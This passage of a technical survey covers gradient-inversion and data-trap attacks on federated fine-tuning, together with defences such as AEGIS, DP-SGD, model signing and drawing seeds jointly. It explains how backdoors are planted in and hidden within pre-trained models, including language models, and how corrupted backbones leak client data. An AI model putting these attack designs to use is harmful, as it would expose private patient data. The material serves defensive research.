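An attacker can adapt to longer local training. PEFTLeak still recovered clear CIFAR-100 patches after a client had trained for five passes over its data before sending an update. That test used a variant of binning that Fowl and colleagues had designed for federated averaging. In this variant, an input affects only the neuron for its own bin, so the server does not need to subtract one neuron's update from another's. The results are shown as example images, without a recovery rate. PEFTLeak failed in Badiya and colleagues' test, but the two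 results could both hold if the attack survives one long round but not many rounds without fresh malicious weights.

Two other attacks, by Shi and colleagues and by Diana and colleagues, also remained partly effective despite local training. Nobody appears to have tested data traps in a federation.

Sami and colleagues report no test of *MineGrad* with several local steps, and their experiments with Adam cover only the first step. The attack would probably deteriorate quickly on varied data, because later batches can still affect its columns.

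### Pruning, quantisation and small amounts of noise

Clients sometimes compress their updates to save bandwidth. Pruning sets the smallest entries of a gradient to zero, and quantisation rounds the entries to a few allowed values. Both discard information, so researchers have also tested them as defences.

Pruning did not stop *MineGrad*. Sami and colleagues removed up to 99% of the gradient entries, and the server still recovered the text. The attack sets nearly all the entries to zero except those that carry the target tokens, so pruning mostly deleted zeros. On an uncorrupted model, pruning that much would have removed some of the signal.

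Random noise did little better, as recovery stayed high with Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 1 added to every gradient entry. A somewhat larger fixed amount of noise would not solve this, because the server controls the size of the gradient. In *MineGrad*, the gradient is proportional to the large weights in the classification head, so doubling those weights doubles the gradient while the noise stays the same.

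Clipping the gradients to 1 stopped the attack, and Sami and colleagues suggest that clipping could be a better defence. But clipping alone may be easy to bypass. If it shrinks the whole gradient by one factor, the gradient's direction stays the same, and their own attack on Adam updates identified words from little more than direction. Clipping is much more useful when the client adds noise afterwards, because the server can then no longer overcome the noise by making the gradient larger.

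Sami and colleagues measured how noise, pruning and quantisation affect the quality of the images PEFTLeak recovers, but did not recommend any of them as a sufficient defence. They call instead for differentially private fine-tuning, for which DP-SGD is the standard method.

### Defences that help a different attacker

A defence can increase leakage. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* that standard protections, if used wrongly, could improve the quality of reconstructed images by 10–15% compared with no defence. Their attacker is a client that sends manipulated updates and tries to reconstruct other clients' data from what the server sends back.

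A client can attempt this because it receives the global model every round. The change between rounds is an average of all clients' updates, and the attacker knows its own. Yue and colleagues tested the attack against noise added by clients and against *robust aggregation*, in which the server discards or overrides unusual updates to prevent sabotage.

One likely reason robust aggregation can backfire is that it may combine fewer updates. Krum, a well-known rule, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. If the five hospitals used Krum, the change in the global model would be one hospital's update instead of a mixture of five.

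The finding means that the hospitals cannot assume that combining defences against two different threats will give them the full protection of both. It does not show that noise helps a malicious server or a supplier.

### AEGIS and the three text channels

Some defences block the particular gradients that an attack reads. *AEGIS* (2026) does this for language models, and identifies three channels through which text leaks:

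- The gradient of the attention layer's output matrix spans a small space that reveals which tokens the client used. DAGER relies on this kind of test.
- In the gradient of the embedding table, normally only the rows for words in the text are non-zero.
- The gradient of the first fully connected layer in each block spans a similarly revealing space, which an attacker can use if the other two channels are closed.

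Closing only one or two channels achieves little because the attacker can use the others. AEGIS therefore freezes the attention matrices, which removes their gradients. It also adds noise to the embedding gradient until every row has a similar size, and to the first fully connected layer in each block. The client uses the same altered gradient in its own training step, so it keeps no clean version that could leak later.

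In tests on 11 language models and six datasets, AEGIS reduced the attacks' word-overlap score from at least 0.87 to at most 0.005, where 1 is perfect. The models predicted test text at least as well as without the defence. In the same study, ordinary noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 did not stop DAGER.

These results assume that the server follows the protocol and has not tampered with the model weights, and that each client takes one local step. *AEGIS* classes servers that modify the model as a stronger threat outside its scope. The formal proofs cover only the first two channels.

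A corrupted model could probably open a fourth channel. AEGIS leaves the second fully connected layer in each block trainable and unmasked so that the model can still learn. The gradient of that layer is a weighted sum of the inputs it receives from the first layer. In an honest model, those inputs are scrambled versions of the tokens. PEFTLeak's backbone shows that an attacker can set the first layer to pass the embeddings on intact, and the unmasked gradient would then contain sums of readable embeddings. Nobody has reported testing this. More generally, AEGIS protects only the locations already known to leak, and an attacker who sets the weights can create others.

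### Clipping and noise in DP-SGD

DP-SGD limits the influence of each training example on the whole gradient, wherever in the model that influence appears. Abadi and colleagues introduced it in 2016. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The client draws a random batch, including each example with probability q.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example and clips it to a maximum length C, replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C).
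3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry.
4. It divides by the expected batch size and updates the weights.

With a clipping bound of C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), as does a gradient of (3000, 4000). An attacker can make the model produce a very large gradient for an example, but clipping still limits its length to 1 before the client adds noise of a size it has chosen.

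This should also interfere with data traps, which need a very large gradient to close.

The guarantee compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single example. Let M be the randomised training procedure and S any set of possible results. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one example can therefore multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ, which Feng and Tramèr set at 0.00001. The proof adds up the leakage over all the steps, so training longer with the same noise gives a larger ε.

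### What epsilon permits

Ignoring δ, the result of training can raise or lower an attacker's odds that a record was in the data by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 for ε = 1 and 2,981 for ε = 8. Suppose an attacker starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that a certain patient's scan was used, which is odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, the odds can rise to 2.7 to 99, or about 2.7%. At ε = 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 99, or about 97%.

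| Attacker's initial belief | Highest belief at ε = 1 | At ε = 3 | At ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 95% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 2% | 75% |

For membership inference, then, ε = 8 formally permits near certainty.

Reconstruction is different, because e^ε multiplies the chance that the attacker would have produced the record anyway. Suppose an attacker has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a recognisable copy of a particular slide when it is not in the data. Even at ε = 8, including the slide can raise that chance to only about 1.3 in 100,000, most of which comes from δ. A short secret has much less protection, since the attacker's chance of recovering a four-digit code could rise from 1 in 10,000 to 30%.

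The guarantee also applies to each example separately. If a patient contributes eight slides and the client trains with ε = 1 per slide, the bound for the patient is ε = 8. A hospital that wants to protect patients has to clip and account for each patient's slides together, or choose a much smaller ε.

### How a corrupted model uses up the guarantee

Feng and Tramèr showed that the supplier of a pre-trained model can create the worst case assumed in the differential privacy proof, then detect it from the finished model alone. In this worst case, some weight receives a large gradient if and only if one particular record is present. The proof also assumes that the attacker sees every noisy step. Many developers have accepted large values of ε because they believe real leakage is far lower, since both assumptions seemed unlikely to hold for an outsider who sees only the finished model.

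Their design uses the planted unit from their membership inference attack, in a frozen backbone. The unit outputs a large number h for the target record, and all the other features are zero for that record. The client trains only the final layer. For the weight that connects the unit to class j, the target's gradient is

h(sⱼ − yⱼ)

where sⱼ is the predicted probability of class j, and yⱼ is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. Because h is so large, nearly all of the target's gradient falls on these few weights.

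If the model confidently puts the target in the wrong class, the target's gradient after clipping to length 1 is about 0.71 on the weight for the wrong class, −0.71 on the weight for the right class, and close to zero elsewhere. No other record affects these two weights, so they receive only noise when the target is absent from a batch. Each time the target is present, it pushes them in the same direction by the full amount that clipping allows.

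An attacker who can only query the model gets nearly the same evidence as one who can read its weights. The attacker queries the model on the target before and after fine-tuning, takes the change in the gap between the two classes' scores, and divides it by √2·h. This works because h is known and large enough to make everything else negligible.

Feng and Tramèr tested the design on a small image network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They used the two noise distributions to calculate the leakage instead of estimating it from thousands of training runs. The table gives their results for training the final layer, assuming that all of the target's gradient falls on the chosen weights.

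| Proven limit on ε | Leakage shown | Largest permitted change in odds | Change shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.7 times | 1.9 times |
| 3 | 2.2 | 20 times | 8.9 times |
| 5 | 3.6 | 148 times | 37 times |
| 8 | 5.8 | 2,981 times | 317 times |

The leakage reaches 64–73% of the proven ε. Feng and Tramèr call this nearly tight. That is a fair description of the gap in ε, but at ε = 8 the gap corresponds to a factor of about nine in the odds. They also showed that the gap narrows as the client adds more noise per step.

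The factor of 317 describes the most revealing outcomes, and most training runs give the attacker much weaker evidence. In the ε = 8 experiment, the client trained for 156 passes through the data, so the target record appeared in about 156 batches and moved the attacker's measurement by 156 units. The accumulated noise had a standard deviation of about 125 units. If the record was equally likely to be present or absent, an attacker would guess right about 73% of the time. By a rough calculation, evidence strong enough to multiply the odds by 317 would appear in only about 4 of every 100,000 runs in which the record was present.

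The attack is also limited to membership inference, so it does not reconstruct any data. It requires the wrong class to stay the same throughout training. A supplier who controls the final layer can ensure this, but if the client sets that layer's starting weights at random, noise could change which wrong class is favoured. Feng and Tramèr treated that risk as negligible. Freezing the backbone helps the supplier because neither training nor noise can then change the planted unit.

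DP-SGD's privacy guarantee still holds when the pre-trained model is corrupted. The proof doesn't depend on the starting weights being trustworthy, so the bound covers any initialisation that the supplier prepared without access to the client's data. However, the client can no longer assume, as people had, that actual leakage will be well below the bound. Feng and Tramèr cite a production federated system with an ε above 8 as an example of a setting that is unsafe when the model's supplier is untrusted. A client with an unverified backbone should choose ε as if an attacker could extract as much information as the bound allows.

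The client needs to do the clipping and add the noise with code it trusts. If the code arrives with the model, a dishonest supplier could leave out both steps.

### Who adds the noise

Differential privacy protects against a malicious server only if the noise is added before the server sees the update. Yue and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In *local* differential privacy, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update. In *central* differential privacy, clients send updates without noise, and the server adds noise after combining them. In *distributed* differential privacy, each client adds a small share of the noise and relies on secure aggregation to hide the individual updates.

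When clients add noise independently, the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of clients. Suppose the guarantee requires a standard deviation of 1. If five hospitals each add that much noise, the sum has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. In the distributed version, each hospital needs to add only about 0.45 for the sum to reach 1.

| Noise | Protects against the server? | Protects against someone who has the finished model? | Noise in the sum of five updates |
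|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Yes | Yes | 2.2 |
| Distributed | Yes, if enough other clients are honest | Yes | 1 |
| Central | No | Yes, if the server really adds it | 1 |

Central noise may be enough if the hospitals trust the university that runs their server and worry only about an outside supplier. It does not protect against PEFTLeak or *MineGrad*, where the server itself reads the updates.

Secure aggregation with distributed noise protects the victim better than secure aggregation alone. A server can remove the other hospitals' gradients from the sum by sending them models that produce zero gradients, but those hospitals still add their noise. Hospitals that collude with the server can leave out their noise or subtract it, and if four of the five do so, only the victim's own noise of 0.45 remains.

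### The cost in accuracy

Researchers disagree about how much accuracy a client loses by adding noise. Sami and colleagues expect private fine-tuning of adapters to have little effect on accuracy, but did not measure it. *AEGIS* cites earlier work on language models to argue that noise strong enough to resist reconstruction reduces accuracy substantially. Yue and colleagues say the loss tends to be worse when clients have small datasets that differ from one another, as hospitals often do.

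The noise hurts small clients because it is larger when the batch is smaller. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the average of a batch's clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, while the noise has a typical length of √d / B, where d is the number of trainable weights and B is the batch size.

| Trainable part of one 768 by 768 matrix | Noise length, batch of 32 | Noise length, batch of 500 |
|---|---|---|
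| All 589,824 weights | 24 | 1.5 |
| LoRA at rank 8, 12,288 weights | 3.5 | 0.22 |

Noise partly cancels over many steps, so training can succeed even when the noise in each step is larger than the gradient. But a hospital with a few hundred images cannot use batches of 500. Adapters and LoRA help here because training fewer weights means adding less noise overall.

Loosening the privacy guarantee does not always improve the model. When Feng and Tramèr trained only the final layer, test accuracy was 36% at ε = 1 and 42% at both ε = 3 and ε = 8. Training three layers instead of one at ε = 3 raised accuracy to 52%. The hospitals could run the same comparison on public slides before training on patient data, to find the smallest ε that still gives a usable model.

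## What would make a shared initialisation trustworthy?

Before trusting a downloaded model, a hospital may want to know that the file is the one the supplier released, that the supplier is honest, or that training on the weights cannot expose patient data, whoever made them. Cryptography can verify the file and make dishonesty easier to trace, but it cannot show that the supplier is honest. Inspecting the weights cannot rule out exposure, because a server can recover some data even from updates to an uncorrupted model.

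| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on the model files | The named supplier released these files | Whether the supplier corrupted them |
| Comparing hashes between clients | Everyone received the same model | Whether that model is safe |
| Backbone from a source independent of the server | Whoever reads the updates did not prepare the backbone | Collusion, and data traps in published weights |
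| Starting values that the clients draw themselves | Nobody planted values in the added modules before the first round | The backbone, and later rounds |
| DP-SGD, run with trusted code | A limit on leakage from any starting weights | Leakage up to that limit |

### Signatures and hashes

A *hash* is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A *digital signature* ties the hash to a publisher, who signs it with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

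*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released the format in June 2025. A model usually consists of several files, so the publisher lists them all with their hashes and signs the list. The list can include weights, configuration files, the tokenizer and datasets. The signature goes in a separate file, so the publisher does not have to repackage the model.

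The hospitals would need a signature on the whole shared initialisation. If it covered only the backbone, someone could still replace the starting values of the adapters or LoRA matrices, which PEFTLeak and *MineGrad* also need to control.

A valid signature gives the hospitals someone to hold responsible, but it does not show that the weights are safe, because a supplier can corrupt a model and then sign it. Publishers can sign through Sigstore, a service that records every signing event in a public log. A supplier that prepared a corrupted copy just for the hospitals would then have to leave it unsigned or have its signing recorded in the log.

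### What model hubs check

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has used the OpenSSF format to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, that signs each model automatically during upload. It uses the uploader's account as the identity and shows users whether the signature is valid. This is convenient, but an attacker who took over a publisher's account could presumably get a valid signature for a corrupted model.

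In mid-2026, Hugging Face's security documentation listed an older method, in which publishers sign their uploads with GPG keys, but not the OpenSSF format. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that such a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety. Hugging Face's *Changelog* reports that since June 2026 publishers have also been able to upload from automated build systems without storing a password-like token there, which removes one secret that could be stolen.

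Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that the site also scans every file each time a publisher changes a repository. A separate scan covers *pickle* files, which commonly store weights and can run code when a user opens them. Outside security firms add their own scans, and VirusTotal (2025) announced a collaboration to check model files for unsafe loading behaviour.

These scans look for malicious code. The weights of a data trap or a PEFTLeak backbone are ordinary numbers, so a file containing them would probably pass. Simple statistical tests would probably catch some of the attacks on fine-tuning, so Google (2025) overstated the problem when it argued for model signing on its security blog and called models "an uninspectable collection of weights". However, the hubs do not describe running such tests.

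### Comparing copies between clients

Some attacks, including several that defeat secure aggregation, require the server to send different models to different clients. One example is the version of *MineGrad* that silences every client except its two targets. The hospitals can detect this by hashing the model they each receive in every round and comparing the hashes. They have to do so over a channel the server does not control, because otherwise the server could pass on false hashes.

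They could also build the comparison into secure aggregation. In the earlier example, two hospitals shared the random number 7, which one added and the other subtracted. Each could instead compute its number from a shared secret and the hash of the model it received. The numbers would then cancel only if the models match. Otherwise, one hospital might add 7 while the other subtracts 12, and the server would get a meaningless total.

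Matching hashes show only that everyone has the same model. Under full fine-tuning, the weights change every round, and a hospital cannot tell from a hash whether the server averaged the updates correctly or altered the result for everyone. A frozen backbone is easier to protect because the hospitals can check it against the supplier's signature once, keep it, and refuse any replacement.

### A backbone from an independent source

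Suppose the hospitals choose a frozen backbone from a publisher unconnected to the university that runs their server, download it directly and check its signature. PEFTLeak and *MineGrad* both need a corrupted backbone and access to the updates. Only the publisher could then corrupt the backbone, and only the university would see the updates, so the two would have to collude to carry out either attack as designed.

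This separation does not stop attacks that work with an honest backbone. The university could still run a passive attack, ask the hospitals to add Badiya and colleagues' position vectors, or send Shi and colleagues' full-size adapter. The separation also helps much less under full fine-tuning, because the server can alter the whole model in any later round.

Data traps also remain possible if the hospitals fine-tune the backbone and publish the finished weights. The backbone's publisher can then read its traps without the university's help. With a language model, the publisher may not even need the weights, since the secret-instruction attack requires only the model's ordinary answers.

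### What the theorem on undetectable backdoors covers

Inspecting the weights does not remove the need to trust the supplier, because inspection can miss a *backdoor*, which lets whoever planted it change a classifier's answer by slightly altering the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company could then charge applicants to tell them which small change to their application, such as a few digits of the amount, guarantees approval.

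One of their constructions can add a backdoor to any classifier. The altered model checks whether certain digits of the input form a valid digital signature and changes its answer if they do. Someone without the private key cannot efficiently find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The backdoor can also survive further training. But the guarantee against detection covers only testers who are limited to querying the model. A hospital that has the weights might notice the signature check.

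In another construction, the dishonest trainer follows the standard procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even with the weights, the architecture and the training data, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one, provided that certain mathematical problems used in cryptography are as hard as researchers believe. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for random Fourier features, a method that trains a simple classifier on top of fixed random features. They proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, under a different assumption.

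Their conclusion that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible therefore means only that no efficient test can catch every backdoor. Some backdoors may still be detectable, and the stronger construction does not cover pre-trained transformers.

The theorem also concerns altered outputs rather than data theft. Ordinary testing misses its backdoors because the inputs that trigger them almost never occur by chance. The bank, for example, has no input with a valid signature. A data trap must respond to the client's ordinary data to capture anything, so a hospital already holds images that would reveal one.

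So data theft may be harder to hide than an altered output, but that does not guarantee that a client will find it. Feng and Tramèr's unit for membership inference is closer to the theorem's setting because it responds to a single record. A hospital that does not know which record the supplier chose would have to notice one strange result among thousands.

### Replies that do not require finding the backdoor

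Another option is to test inputs instead of models. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a defender who receives a particular input and must decide whether it activates a backdoor. The hospitals could do something similar before training by measuring the gradient each image would produce and leaving out images whose gradients have extreme values. That might keep images out of data traps, but it could also remove unusual cases that the model needs to learn from.

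Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, show that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without detecting the backdoor. Their methods draw on random self-reducibility, which means working out the answer to one question from the answers to random ones. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a user suspects that the input 5 triggers a backdoor. The user picks a random number, such as 12, and asks the model about 17 (5 + 12) and 12. The model answers 51 and 36, and the user subtracts to get 15, the correct answer for 5, without ever giving the model that input.

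The approach depends on the true answers following a suitable pattern, and it is hard to see what pattern diagnoses from slides would follow. It also repairs only predictions, while gradient inversion uses the updates that a client sends during training, and repairing predictions does not retract updates already sent.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) further limits where the theorem applies. It proves that an attacker who plants a backdoor only by adding training examples with chosen labels cannot hide the trigger rule cryptographically, because a defender can learn the rule through the same training procedure as the model. The defender needs the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used.

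Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit the proof. When the secret rule was easy to learn, the attacker could install it and the defender could recover it. When the rule relied on a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. But Kaneko's result does not cover backdoors planted directly in the weights, such as those used by data traps, PEFTLeak and *MineGrad*.

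### Cleaning a suspect backbone

A client might also try to clean a model before relying on it. *Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) considers a user who has limited computing power and trusts neither the downloaded image encoder (the backbone) nor the training data. Its method, T-Core, starts with a few examples that look trustworthy and gradually adds more, rather than trying to find everything malicious. It uses these examples to identify parts of the encoder that seem clean, then trains the classifier with those parts and the trusted data.

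The experiments covered five attacks on encoders and seven on datasets. T-Core outperformed all 14 existing defences in the comparison. A defence was successful if the finished classifier was accurate and ignored the attacker's triggers, so the results do not show whether T-Core prevents data theft.

There are reasons to doubt that T-Core would clean a corrupted initialisation. A data trap may look trustworthy because it is designed to respond to clean examples. T-Core also trains on the full dataset before it cleans anything, so a hospital would have to do that step privately and discard the resulting weights in case they had captured an image. PEFTLeak's backbone also contains almost no useful features for T-Core to recover.

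Cleaning and testing must also deal with backdoors that are inactive when the client downloads the model. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes one that activates after the victim fine-tunes the whole model on clean data. The attacker first uses simulated victims to search for a small image pattern that should take effect only after fine-tuning, then trains the encoder on both the normal task and the backdoor, and finally suppresses the backdoor before release. The attacker needs a small public dataset for a similar task but no access to the victim's data.

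One test closely matches the five hospitals' situation. The victim fine-tuned a ResNet on lymph-node slides from three hospitals and used it on slides from another. The model was 88% accurate on ordinary slides. Adding the pattern changed its answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 72% of the slides that showed a tumour.

Jin and colleagues tried seven defences. Six failed to remove the backdoor reliably, damaged the model, or let the backdoor return after further fine-tuning. The seventh worked only on CLIP models.

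This attack steals no data, but it matters for privacy because it shows that a model can pass a test when downloaded and then change its behaviour through normal training. A supplier might be able to delay data theft in a similar way, although the experiments did not examine this. Data traps, by contrast, are open at the start and close during training. A client that relies on testing would therefore need to test both before and during training.

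### Starting values the clients draw themselves

For models with tampered random numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest a more direct remedy of letting the client supply the randomness or having several parties generate it together. The hospitals cannot redo the supplier's pre-training, but they can apply this remedy to everything they add to the backbone.

The hospitals would generate the starting values of the adapters, LoRA matrices and classification head from a shared random *seed*, a number from which standard software produces the same sequence of random values at every hospital. To choose the seed, each hospital picks a random number and publishes its hash. Once all the hashes are public, the hospitals reveal their numbers and add them up to get the seed. No hospital can change its number after seeing the others, and one honest hospital is enough to make the seed unpredictable.

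They should do this after fixing the backbone. A supplier who knew the starting values in advance could design the backbone around them, for instance by connecting data traps to the classes most likely to close them.

The effects described below are predictions from how the attacks work, not experimental results.

PEFTLeak needs adapter neurons whose weights match one position vector and whose biases act as thresholds. Random starting values provide neither. The large position vectors would still dominate each neuron's sum, so a typical neuron would activate at about half the positions, regardless of what the patches there contain. For 32 CIFAR images with four patches each, it would blend about 64 patches instead of isolating one.

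Random adapters should stop the exact calculation without making the corrupted backbone harmless. The backbone would still pass nearly intact patches to the adapters. With 24 adapters of 64 neurons each, the server would receive up to 1,536 blends of only 128 patches. Many of the blends would probably be redundant, especially in a task with two classes, but the server might use them to narrow its search for the original patches, as Bouros and Liavas do with ordinary networks.

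With LoRA's usual starting values, the first gradient for B is zero, so the server in MineGrad could not read the target tokens from it. A does receive a gradient, but at rank 4, each 768-number embedding affects it only through the four numbers that B produces, which are mixed with those from other tokens. A random classification head would also lack the large weights that make one class almost certain, so the server could no longer rely on a known scale.

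Random starting values would not stop data traps, because Feng and Tramèr designed them for a client who adds a new random classification head. The hospitals would still benefit a little from drawing the head themselves, because more traps fail when the supplier does not control it.

The protection also weakens after the first round, when the server sends new values for the added modules and, if dishonest, could send PEFTLeak's thresholds. The hospitals could limit this by clipping every update to a maximum length, such as 1. An average of such updates is never longer than 1, so a larger change between rounds would show that the server hadn't just averaged them. A dishonest server could still move towards malicious values in small steps over many rounds.

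Clients can also refuse changes to the architecture. This would stop Shi and colleagues' adapter, with its unusual activation function, and Badiya and colleagues' extra position vectors. Clients seem to lose little by refusing the vectors, which barely improved accuracy. Refusing architecture changes would not stop PEFTLeak or *MineGrad*, which use standard adapters and LoRA modules.

### Code that comes with the weights

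All these measures assume that the client runs trustworthy software. If a supplier or server can get its own code into the training process, it does not need to corrupt the weights.

*Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which a few malicious lines of code make the client's model memorise private images while it learns its normal task. The server recovered nearly 512 good-quality images per attack on CIFAR-10 and nearly 64 on ImageNet. The attack worked with federated averaging and evaded five detection methods that look for signs of tampering in the model or its gradients.

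Running code from a model's publisher is common. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* reports that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require it. The paper also cites a study that found more than 45,000 repositories across five platforms with code that runs automatically. None of the platforms isolated that code from the rest of the user's computer. Training offline does not keep secrets safe, because the code can hide them in the finished model for the attacker to extract later.

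A hospital can avoid much of this risk by using a trusted library's own version of the architecture and refusing any code from the publisher. It should also load the weights from a format such as safetensors, which stores only the numbers, so loading the file does not run code. These steps rule out some models, particularly new designs that standard libraries do not yet support. If a hospital needs such a model, someone has to review the code, and a signature can then confirm that nobody has changed it since the review. A scanner helps catch obvious malware, but Hugging Face warns that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof".

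### Official guidance

The US standards institute NIST (2025) treats third-party models as a supply-chain risk in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It notes that attackers can offer maliciously designed pre-trained models, and that backdoors can survive fine-tuning and additional safety training. It recommends keeping records of where models come from and scanning their files, but says that finding a poisoned model requires new methods, and calls robustness to this kind of poisoning "a critical open problem".

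Its broadest advice is to treat models as untrusted components and design applications to limit the damage from outputs that an attacker controls. This advice addresses altered outputs better than data theft. For example, a hospital could have a doctor check every diagnosis and still send readable patient images in its updates. To apply the advice to fine-tuning, the hospital would also have to treat the updates and the finished weights as possible leaks.

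NIST recommends differential privacy together with audits that measure actual leakage. Many audits add artificial records, called canaries, to the training data and test whether the finished model reveals them. Such an audit could miss leakage from a corrupted model. If the supplier planted a unit that responds only to one real patient's record, the canaries would not activate it, and the measured leakage would look normal. The hospital should therefore not accept a larger ε for a backbone it cannot verify because of a good audit result.
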